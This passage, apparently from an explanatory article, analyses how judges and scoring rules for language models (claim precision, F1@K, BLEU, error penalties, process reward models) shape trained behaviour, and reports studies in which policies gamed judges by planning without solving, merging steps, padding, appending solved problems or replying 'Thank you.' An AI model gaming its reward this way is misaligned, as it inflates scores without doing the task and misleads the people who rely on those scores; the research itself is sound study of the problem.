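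The more precise an answer already is, the more likely a new claim must be to be right before adding it raises the expected precision. Adding a claim that is 60% likely to be right improves an answer with a precision of 50%, but even a claim that is 90% likely to be right lowers the expected precision of an answer at 95%. Suppose a model can make five relevant claims, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 of being right. If it states only the first, its expected precision is 0.99. Adding the others in order lowers this to 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.85. The best answer by this measure is always the single claim most likely to be right.

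Developers know this and usually pair precision with some credit for content. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. To avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, it also calculates precision by dividing the number of supported claims by $T+1$ instead of $T$, the total number of claims. A useful side effect is that one supported claim out of one scores only 0.50 for precision, while ten out of ten score 0.91.

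*Precise Information Control* uses a measure called F1@K for tasks in which the model has to include every claim on a given list. It combines precision with recall, the share of the $K$ listed claims that appear in the answer. If $F$ of the answer's $T$ claims are supported, and those $F$ claims are all different and number fewer than $K$, F1 simplifies to $2F/(T+K)$. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported then raises the expected score if $p > F/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. With 9 supported claims out of 10 and $K = 20$, the score is 0.60 and the threshold is 30%. Adding a claim that is 80% likely to be right lowers expected precision but raises the expected score to 0.63.

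### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

Developers who use a process reward model have to combine its step scores into one score for the whole solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses the lowest step score, the last one or the average. Others multiply or add the scores. Another option is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores. The table compares two solutions in which every step scores 0.97.

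| Rule | Ten steps | Twenty steps | A further step raises the score if its own score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.74 | 0.54 | never (it would have to exceed 1) |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.97 | never |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.97 | above the current average |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | above the current geometric mean |
| Sum | 9.7 | 19.4 | above 0 |
| Sum, with 1 subtracted from each score | −0.3 | −0.6 | never (it would have to exceed 1) |

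Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. The product then estimates the probability that the whole chain is correct, and a chain of twenty steps does have more chances to go wrong than a chain of ten. But multiplying causes problems when a judge compares two solutions that present the same argument in different detail. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty steps at 0.97 give 0.54, so the shorter solution wins even though each step in the longer one scores higher. A model could also merge two steps that score 0.97 each. Together they contribute a factor of 0.94, so merging them raises the total score if the judge gives the merged step 0.95.

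Deleting a step can leave a gap in the reasoning. The judge should then give a lower score to the next step, which no longer follows from the one before, and that can cancel the gain from the deletion. However, Zheng (2026) found in *StrictPRMBench* that the gain often survives. Zheng added copies of solutions with one step deleted to the candidates, and the judge's choice changed an average of 9.6 percentage points more often with the product of the step scores than with their geometric mean.

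Multiplying step scores is wrong for some process reward models. When developers estimate these scores from sampled continuations, each score is already a forecast of how the whole solution will end. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that these forecasts depend on one another, so neither their product nor their minimum makes sense. Using only the last score worked much better for such models. This method does not inherently favor short solutions, because extra steps matter only if they change the final forecast.

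The minimum seems harmless in the table because every step there has the same score. Real scores vary, and more steps mean more chances of a low one. If each step has an independent 10% chance of scoring below 0.5, the minimum falls below 0.5 in 65% of ten-step solutions and 88% of twenty-step ones.

Adding up positive scores has the opposite effect. Twenty mediocre steps at 0.5 add up to 10, while ten excellent steps at 0.97 add up to only 9.7. A model trained on this sum could gain by restating what it has already written. If the judge instead gives 0 for a good step and −1 for a bad one, the sum can never rise, so the shortest solution is the safest. Developers can move between these extremes by subtracting a constant from every score, so that a step raises the total only if it scores above the constant. *Think Through Uncertainty* does this for claims with its $\epsilon$.

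*SCOPE-RL* (2026) computes its reward by multiplying a score for useful steps by several penalty factors and a mild bonus for conciseness. It uses a product because length can cancel out quality in a sum, and it keeps every penalty factor above zero so that a single bad category can't bring the whole reward to zero. Because the bonus multiplies the score for useful steps, a shorter solution gains only if it keeps its useful content.

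### Short translations

Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems long before anyone trained chatbots with judges. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed *BLEU*, which scores a machine translation by comparing it with several human ones. It is based on precision, the share of the machine translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in a human translation.

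A bad translation could score well on plain precision, the share of its words that appear in a human translation. The output "the the the the the the the" scored 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", so the team counted each word only as many times as it appears in the human translation, which reduced the score to 2 out of 7. This change didn't penalize short outputs, so for a sentence about the military obeying the Party, the two-word output "of the" still had perfect precision, because both words and the pair they form occur in the human translations.

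Recall works badly as a remedy when there are several correct translations. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. If the output has $\ell$ words and the human translation closest to it in length has $r$, BLEU multiplies the precision score by $e^{1-r/\ell}$ when $\ell \le r$ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The closest human translations of the sentence about the military have 16 words, so the factor for the two-word output "of the" is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009.

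In simple cases, the brevity penalty is strong enough that deleting wrong words lowers the score. If a 16-word output has 12 words that match a 16-word human translation, and only single words are counted, its precision is 0.75 and there is no penalty. Deleting the four wrong words raises the precision to 1, which would be a perfect score without the penalty. But the penalty multiplies the score of the 12-word output by $e^{-1/3}$, so the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.72.

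BLEU adds up the lengths over a whole set of sentences before applying the brevity penalty, so one short sentence does little harm. Engineers who wanted to tune a system sentence by sentence needed a version that worked for single sentences. The popular BLEU+1 adds one to both the matches and the total when computing precision, because otherwise any sentence without a matching run of four words would score zero. According to *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012), this upset the balance between precision and the brevity penalty, because it raised the precision of short sentences most (one match out of two becomes 2/3, while ten out of twenty becomes 11/21) and left the penalty unchanged.

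Systems tuned on sentence-level BLEU+1 produced translations that were too short, partly because of the smoothing and partly because scoring each sentence separately favoured short outputs. Tuning on the score for the whole set instead produced translations of the right length. E-rater also adds one, but this works against short texts because it adds to a count of errors, whereas BLEU+1 adds to a count of successes.

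The product rule also failed in machine translation, where a neural model scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the highest-scoring translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. For example, twenty words with a probability of 0.7 each give a product of about 0.0008, so an empty translation scores higher if the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand.

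Users rarely saw empty translations because ordinary search methods examined only a small fraction of the possible outputs and usually missed the empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems depended on making the right number of search errors. A judge with the same bias could look equally harmless until someone optimises harder against it.

Penalizing short outputs does not always solve the problem. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for a model that transcribes pages. Its developers subtract points when an output is too long but not when it is too short, because subtracting points for shortness could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. This could happen if, for example, the penalty reaches its maximum at half a page. The empty output and the half page would then lose the same number of points for being short, and the half page could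 lose more for its mistakes. The developers instead multiply the credit for content by a factor that shrinks when the output is much too short. BLEU's brevity penalty is a similar factor.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, $c$ and the threshold in the formula are both zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

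The team examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses LLM judges that score answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 points for a fair answer that contains some factual errors, and 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know". A flawed answer would then score higher than "I don't know", even though the judge is supposed to mark errors down.

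Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. The instructions would specify a confidence level $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". With $v = 1$ and $c = t/(1-t)$, the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should give it. At 60%, it can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points and should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected score of 0. Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

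A test can produce the same incentives without deducting points. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from these scores and dividing by $1-t$ turns them into the version with a penalty. GRPO's rescaling would cancel out this difference anyway. Readers can therefore infer little about a score's effects from whether a developer describes it as punishing errors or rewarding silence.

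The size of the penalty can determine which of two models looks better. The 2026 paper reports how two OpenAI models did on 4,326 short factual questions when nobody told the models how errors would be scored.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it is wrong more than three times as often. The two models tie with a penalty of about 0.08 points per error, and GPT-5-mini scores higher with any larger penalty. With a penalty of a full point, both score below zero and would have done better to answer nothing.

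GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly sensible. When instructed to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. A penalty that discouraged those guesses would prevent many wrong answers and lose few right ones. A penalty for errors can produce the right amount of abstention, as long as its size reflects the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one.

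The right penalty is hard to judge in general, because a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong guess about the load limit of a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the penalty openly, so that a test can measure whether a model adjusts to it even if people disagree about the correct value. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model that abstains sensibly when told the rules may still guess badly what a user would want.

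### What the arithmetic assumes

A model can apply the threshold only if it can estimate $p$ accurately. The 2026 paper tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. All four abstained more when the instructions gave more credit for abstaining, as they should. But under the rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero. They answered too many questions, apparently because they overestimated their reliability on them.

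Training with such a penalty can instead make a model stay silent too often if it estimates $p$ poorly. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and it earns 1 point for each right answer and loses 3 for each error. If it can tell that it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, it should answer only the first half, which gives 45 right answers, 5 wrong ones and a score of 30. If it can't tell the questions apart, each has a 60% chance and none is worth answering. Training would then push the model towards saying nothing, and readers would lose all 45 right answers, even though the penalty and the model's knowledge of the subject were the same in both cases.

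The formula also assumes that the judge finds every error. If it finds only a share $d$ of them and gives the rest full credit, the threshold falls to $1 - v/(d(v+c))$. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75% for a perfect judge and 50% for one that misses half the errors. If the judge misses three-quarters, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. ETS's classroom essay software missed about that share of preposition errors. Kalai and colleagues note that LLM judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct even in mathematics, which can also make a harsh-looking penalty reward bluffs.

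False alarms have the opposite effect because they penalize true claims. If the same judge wrongly marks a quarter of true claims as errors, a true claim earns $0.75 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$ points on average. At any higher rate of false alarms, the model scores better by leaving out even claims that are certain to be true.

The formula also doesn't determine how much credit a vague claim should get. Suppose a model is 60% sure that someone was born on 30 September and 95% sure that they were born in autumn. If the judge gives one point for either claim when it is right and deducts one when it is wrong, the exact date earns 0.2 points on average and the season 0.9. A judge that counts supported claims treats the two alike. It would have to give about 2.2 points for a correct exact date to make that the better choice.

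## Judges that score each reasoning step

Several teams have trained models against process reward models, the judges that score a solution step by step. Their results are direct evidence of how different ways of combining the step scores affect the trained model. Some models learned to plan without ever solving the problem, or to write nothing at all, while others wrote far too much.

### Where step scores come from

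*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) divides process reward models into discriminative and generative ones. Discriminative models are classifiers that output a number for each step directly, while generative models write out their reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research on process reward models concerns mathematics and other formal reasoning, because logic determines whether a step in those fields is correct.

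The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 labels on solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. In an earlier phase, they graded several possible next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

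The judge learns to predict the probability of each label. OpenAI's team chose to count neutral steps as good, so a true step that makes no progress doesn't lower a solution's score. The labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* have a similar middle grade, "OK", which covers repetition and encouragement such as "Good job!". They also assign "BAD" to any step that takes extensive effort to check, even if it is correct. A judge trained on labels like these could easily learn not to penalise empty steps and to give ambitious ones low scores.

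The cheaper method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) calls Monte Carlo estimation, replaces the labellers with sampled continuations and scores each step by how often they reach the correct answer. This doesn't catch empty steps either. Inserting "Good job!" halfway through a sound solution should barely change how often they do, so the remark would get roughly the same score as the step before it.

### A slight bias against long solutions

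OpenAI's team tested four ways of turning step scores into one score for a solution. With each method, the judge picked one of 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems, and the team counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral steps count as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral steps count as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

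The best and worst rules differ by four problems out of 500. The team used the product and counted neutral steps as good. They noted in an appendix that the product creates "a slight bias" against solutions with more steps, but they did not measure it.

In 2023 this seemed minor, and for their purpose it probably was. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning. The judge only chose among finished solutions from a model that had learned to write solutions out step by step, so the candidates would rarely have included an empty reply. A policy in training, however, can move towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that nobody would have thought to include among the candidates.

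### How summed credit collapsed

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a policy trains on step scores. They first trained a judge on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, where the previous best was 56.5. They then used the judge to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each.

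Reinforcement learning needs a rule for how much credit each step gets for the outcome. The usual rule gives a step its own score plus the scores of all later steps, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$. Cheng and colleagues proposed giving it the lowest of those scores instead, $\min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$, and giving steps after the worst one no credit or blame. They reasoned that people who use these judges to choose between solutions often compare the solutions by their weakest steps, so training should use the same criterion.

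In practice they approximate the minimum by multiplying each score $r_i$ by the weight $e^{-r_i/T} / \sum_j e^{-r_j/T}$, which is largest for the lowest scores, and then adding up as usual. The smaller $T$ is, the closer the result is to the true minimum.

The table shows both rules applied to one response from the training runs, with $T = 1$ (training used 0.1). The first three steps are only thoughts about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. The judge gave negative scores to the steps with errors.

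| Step | Part | Judge's score | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
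| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed credit, all three thinking steps become more likely and all six solving steps become less likely. Even step 4, which the judge rated as good, becomes less likely, because the bad steps after it bring its total below zero. This trains the policy to think and then stop. Minimum-based credit makes every step of this failed response less likely, especially step 5, where the first error occurs.

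The training runs followed the pattern in the table. With summed credit, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25 (one update of the model, not a step of reasoning). By training step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. *Logs of PURE*, the team's published notes on training with its method, PURE, adds that by training step 300 the judge's score had risen while the share of right answers had fallen to zero.

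Training still collapsed when the team checked the final answers to 800 of the problems against the true answers. But when they supplied true answers for all 8,000, training with summed credit was stable and reached an average of 51.2. So the summing rule doesn't cause collapse on its own, and the paper's title is a little too strong. The rule fails when most of the policy's reward comes from the step judge.

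### Planning, one long step, and "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies raised the judge's score without solving problems, and each has a different cause.

The first is to think without solving the problem, which comes from the credit rule. Asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$, one policy wrote seven steps with headings, advising the reader to rewrite the terms with identities, combine the constants and explore relationships between the angles. The response was long, but it never put in a number or gave the answer, which is 12.

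The second is to write the whole solution as a single step. Here the cause is the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from a response's score to compare it with other responses to the same problem. In one version, the team subtracted the other responses' average score per step once for every step in the response, so responses with more steps lost more. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses both have a total of 0.6. A response with two steps keeps 0.4, while one with eight steps ends up at −0.2.

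The software split responses into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. Each response became one extremely long step. In one example, a policy works through a triangle problem in more than twenty lines without a blank one and gets $\sqrt{545}$, when the right answer is 30. The judge could give only one score for the whole response, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The team fixed this by calculating the baseline per token, using a fixed maximum length so that the baseline did not depend on the response's length or number of steps.

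Fewer steps therefore did not mean fewer words, and anyone measuring whether a judge makes models say less has to count steps and words separately. *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more efficiently, similarly points out that a longer response may contain fewer steps, and that penalising length in tokens can make a model drop its reasoning altogether. The paper proposes penalising the number of steps instead, but it counts steps by paragraph, which is the count that Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to exploit.

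The third is to write no solution at all. Policies learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to send nothing, and the judge gave these replies high scores. It scores each step from the question and the text so far, so it cannot detect that nothing follows. "Thank you." contains no mistake and would be harmless as the opening of a longer answer. This was the most common of the three when the policy trained on step scores alone, and the team considers it inevitable with judges of this design. They suggested generative judges, which write out their reasoning, as a possible remedy, but such judges can also accept nearly empty answers.

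This is the clearest case so far of a judge that rewards saying less, and minimum-based credit doesn't remove the incentive. If a response contains only "Thank you." and that scores 0.9, its minimum is 0.9, and adding a real attempt at the problem can only leave that minimum unchanged or lower it. The judge's inability to look ahead is a fair explanation, but a rule that gave credit for progress would also have made the empty reply unattractive.

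### What the repair achieved

Minimum-based credit delayed the empty-reply hack. With step scores alone, the policy improved steadily until about training step 270, when the hack appeared and the share of right answers fell sharply while the judge's score rose. The hack occurred in every run that relied only on the judge.

Adding correct answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable. On those 800 problems, the answer check gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an empty reply. The effect evidently carried over to the other 7,200. The table shows the average score over the five benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

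| Training signal | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Step scores only, minimum-based | 49.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| True answers only | 48.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, plus true answers for 10% | 53.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 deserves some caution because nearly all of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5 and each of the others 60.0. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are within a point of each other, at 45 to 46. The training notes also report 48.3 with 80 true answers and 50.9 with 8,000, so there is no clear relationship between the number of answers and the result. The combined method also led on the two other models, by two or three points. The stability result is more convincing, because the runs without true answers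 repeatedly failed in the same way.

Even the combined method could fail. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at training step 365, and this time the responses got longer. Wrong responses had been long and repetitive for a while without disrupting training. At training step 361, a few long, repetitive responses happened to end in right answers and earned full credit. Within five updates, the model had learned to repeat itself until it hit the length limit. Scoring such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

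### The same judge, inflated and deflated

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge without human labels or true answers. A language model checked every solution 16 times, and each step got the label that most checks gave it. They then used this same judge to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several reward formulas, which helps separate the effect of the formula from that of the judge.

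One formula gave 60% of the weight to the judge's final verdict on the solution and 40% to the share of steps the judge marked correct. Policies responded by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. If a solution has five steps and one is wrong, 80% are correct. Splitting each of the four correct steps into four raises the share to 16 out of 17, or 94%, without fixing the error.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so each correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1 and a correct one-step solution earned 1. Policies trained with it put whole solutions into a single step. Both solutions total 1 at first, but the formula then subtracts the group's average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.2, the ten-step solution's total falls to −1 and the one-step solution's to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues had found the same per-step penalty in their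 baseline.

Policies also learned the cruder trick of adding an unrelated problem they had already solved to the end of their answer, and the judge gave full marks for that problem. Strict format rules, such as allowing only one final answer with nothing after it, stopped this.

The simplest formula held up well. It used only the judge's final yes-or-no verdict, given after going through the steps, so the number of steps didn't affect the reward. The policy averaged 47.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for training on true answers. A more refined version counts a step only when the judge's rating of it matches the verdict on the whole solution, so good steps in failed solutions aren't punished. On the three benchmarks where the team compared the two, it scored 44.0 against 41.1 for the simple formula. However, without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to inflation, because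 the judge had trouble with very long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong.

### Making the score a forecast of the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge so that it estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is where the solution goes irretrievably wrong, given that it was sound until then. The probability that the whole solution succeeds is then $\prod_t (1-h_t)$. Each step earns a reward of $\log(1-h_t)$, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability. The judge is trained to make the product high for solutions with right final answers and low for those with wrong answers, and to locate the first fatal step.

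This is still the product rule, and every step earns zero or less, so a shorter solution should be safer. Yet the policy trained on these rewards didn't collapse into short answers, and it checked its own work more often as training went on. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the logarithm of an ordinary step judge's scores, response length did collapse. Both set-ups combine scores in the same way, so the difference must lie in what the scores mean. An ordinary judge scores only whether each step is acceptable, so an unfinished solution can pass at every step, while a judge that forecasts the outcome can give it a low score for being unfinished.

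I would expect positive rewards to lengthen responses. With the ordinary judge's untransformed scores, responses did become extremely long and repetitive, while accuracy fell. One policy that was asked for the sum of nine terms ended up writing "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. But the sign of the reward doesn't explain everything, because response length also collapsed when the team rewarded each step with $1-h_t$, which is never negative.

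Trained without any true answers, their policy averages 48.5 across six benchmarks. The average is 42.2 with the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues, 36.9 with an ordinary step judge and 43.7 with training on true answers alone. Nearly half of the lead over the minimum-based method comes from one exam, AIME24, where the difference amounts to five questions. All these runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

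### Using the step judge only as a fallback

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) leaves the judge unchanged but uses its step scores only when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong. If some are right and others wrong, the policy learns only from the answer check. If all are wrong, the answer check gives every response the same score, so the policy can't learn from it. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no right answers on about 46% of the problems in one dataset.

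For comparison, they also trained policies directly on the product of the step scores. The small model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 14.2% with the product alone and 39.6% when the product served only as a fallback. Training on the answer check alone gave 39.8%, and the full method gave 41.6%. Restricting the judge therefore accounted for most of the gain over the product alone, and the full method's handling of step scores added only 2 percentage points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, all the methods tested scored between 61% and 63%.

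On hard problems, training on the product raised the judge's score quickly while correctness stayed flat. A second step judge, not used in training, gave the resulting answers an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the first. Wrong answers with high scores generally had more words and more steps than wrong answers with low scores. The product rule is biased against extra steps, but this judge's tendency to score wordy, well-organised answers higher seems to have outweighed that bias.

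Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method is unaffected by any trick that shifts or stretches all the credits for a problem equally. Padding changes the credits unequally. The method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, so when scores are positive, adding a harmless step raises the credit of every earlier step in that response but leaves other responses unchanged. The fallback rule limits this effect, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

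### What checking the final answer leaves out

Rewards for coverage can also fail, by making a model write too much. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge to write criticisms like those people had written. When the reward was the share of human criticisms it matched, the judge wrote far too many. A reward that balanced this share against precision worked for longer, but late in training the judge repeated identical criticisms, its responses became excessively long, and its final judgements got worse.

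Checking against true answers was the most reliable repair in the studies of mathematics, but it protects only the answer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to explain whether a post broke the rules and then give a verdict of true or false. Its reward depended only on the verdict. Over training, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content left. No judge scored the steps, so a shrinking explanation does not prove that an error penalty is at work. When the explanation matters to readers, it has to be scored too.

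A judge that scores each reasoning step can catch omissions if it also scores completeness. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a judge that checks notes written by a language model after a patient's visit. It scores every statement in the note and gives each medical problem a separate score for completeness. In one example, the note for a patient with neck strain left out a planned MRI scan, and the completeness score for that problem was 0.11 out of 1. A judge that scored only the statements could have caught a false claim the note made about treatment, but not the missing scan.

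## Judges that count false claims

A judge can look for omissions in a clinical note because the patient's visit determines what belongs in it. For most questions people ask a chatbot, such as who Mary I of England was, nobody has a list of what the answer should include, so judges of long factual answers mostly check the claims an answer makes and ignore what it leaves out. Several teams have trained models on these judges' scores. Some of the models learned to make fewer claims, as expected, but others made more, and some of the extra claims had little to do with the question.

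### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most of these judges follow. It scores short biographies written by language models. A language model first lists each biography's atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The software then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a language model decides whether they support it. The score, called factual precision, is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

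SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extends the method beyond biographies. It rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, discards those it classes as irrelevant, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE often extracted claims that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Both kinds of claim easily add to an answer's score.

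The judge VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It reads the neighbouring sentences to work out what a pronoun refers to, runs a Google search for each claim, and shows a language model up to ten results.

An "unsupported" claim need not be false. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The results were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in the same category, so a true but obscure detail lowers an answer's score as much as an invented one. Training a model on this score therefore rewards it for sticking to well-known facts.

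In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked 300 of VeriScore's labels by hand. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a response can be penalized for including true claims.

### Why coverage is hard to measure

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores coverage. Their example is a four-sentence biography of Mary I that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many supported facts they give. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography, of which roughly 7 were supported, and Vicuna gave 46, of which roughly 18 were supported.

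Two of their other findings suggest how a model could raise its score without learning anything. Facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so stopping early would help. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and the average leaves out biographies that a model declines to write, so declining the obscure ones would also help. The team therefore recommends reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals next to the score.

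SAFE and VeriScore estimate coverage with F1@K, which combines precision and recall. They have no list of required claims, so $K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. In VeriScore, $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models made on that kind of question. Questions about a minor actor and about Mary I therefore have the same target, and any supported claim counts towards it, even one that doesn't answer the question. The target also depends on which models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

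Although $K$ is crude, it detects failures that precision misses. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FAITH, a method that uses short questions with short answers as training data. When asked for biographies, this model wrote about one sentence each, with 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision of the six models compared, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its recall was 2%, against 47%.

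Even precision depends on how the evaluator treats answers that make no claims. On a second set of questions, the same model's precision was 10% when the evaluator scored those answers as zero and 78% when it excluded them.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by a team at Meta, is the most detailed test of training a model on such a score. The team had noticed that models trained to reason at length made more unsupported claims than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1's precision, for example, was 10 percentage points lower than DeepSeek-V3's. The team wanted to correct this with reinforcement learning, but warned that rewarding precision alone would lead to short answers, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty.

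They also expected a reward for precision and detail to fail. A model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would be accurate, detailed and useless. Something similar happened in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.)

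Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is again the number of supported claims, and $T$ is the number of all claims. A version of VeriScore that the team sped up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds counts both. $B$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

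The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. They then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more questions. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
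|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
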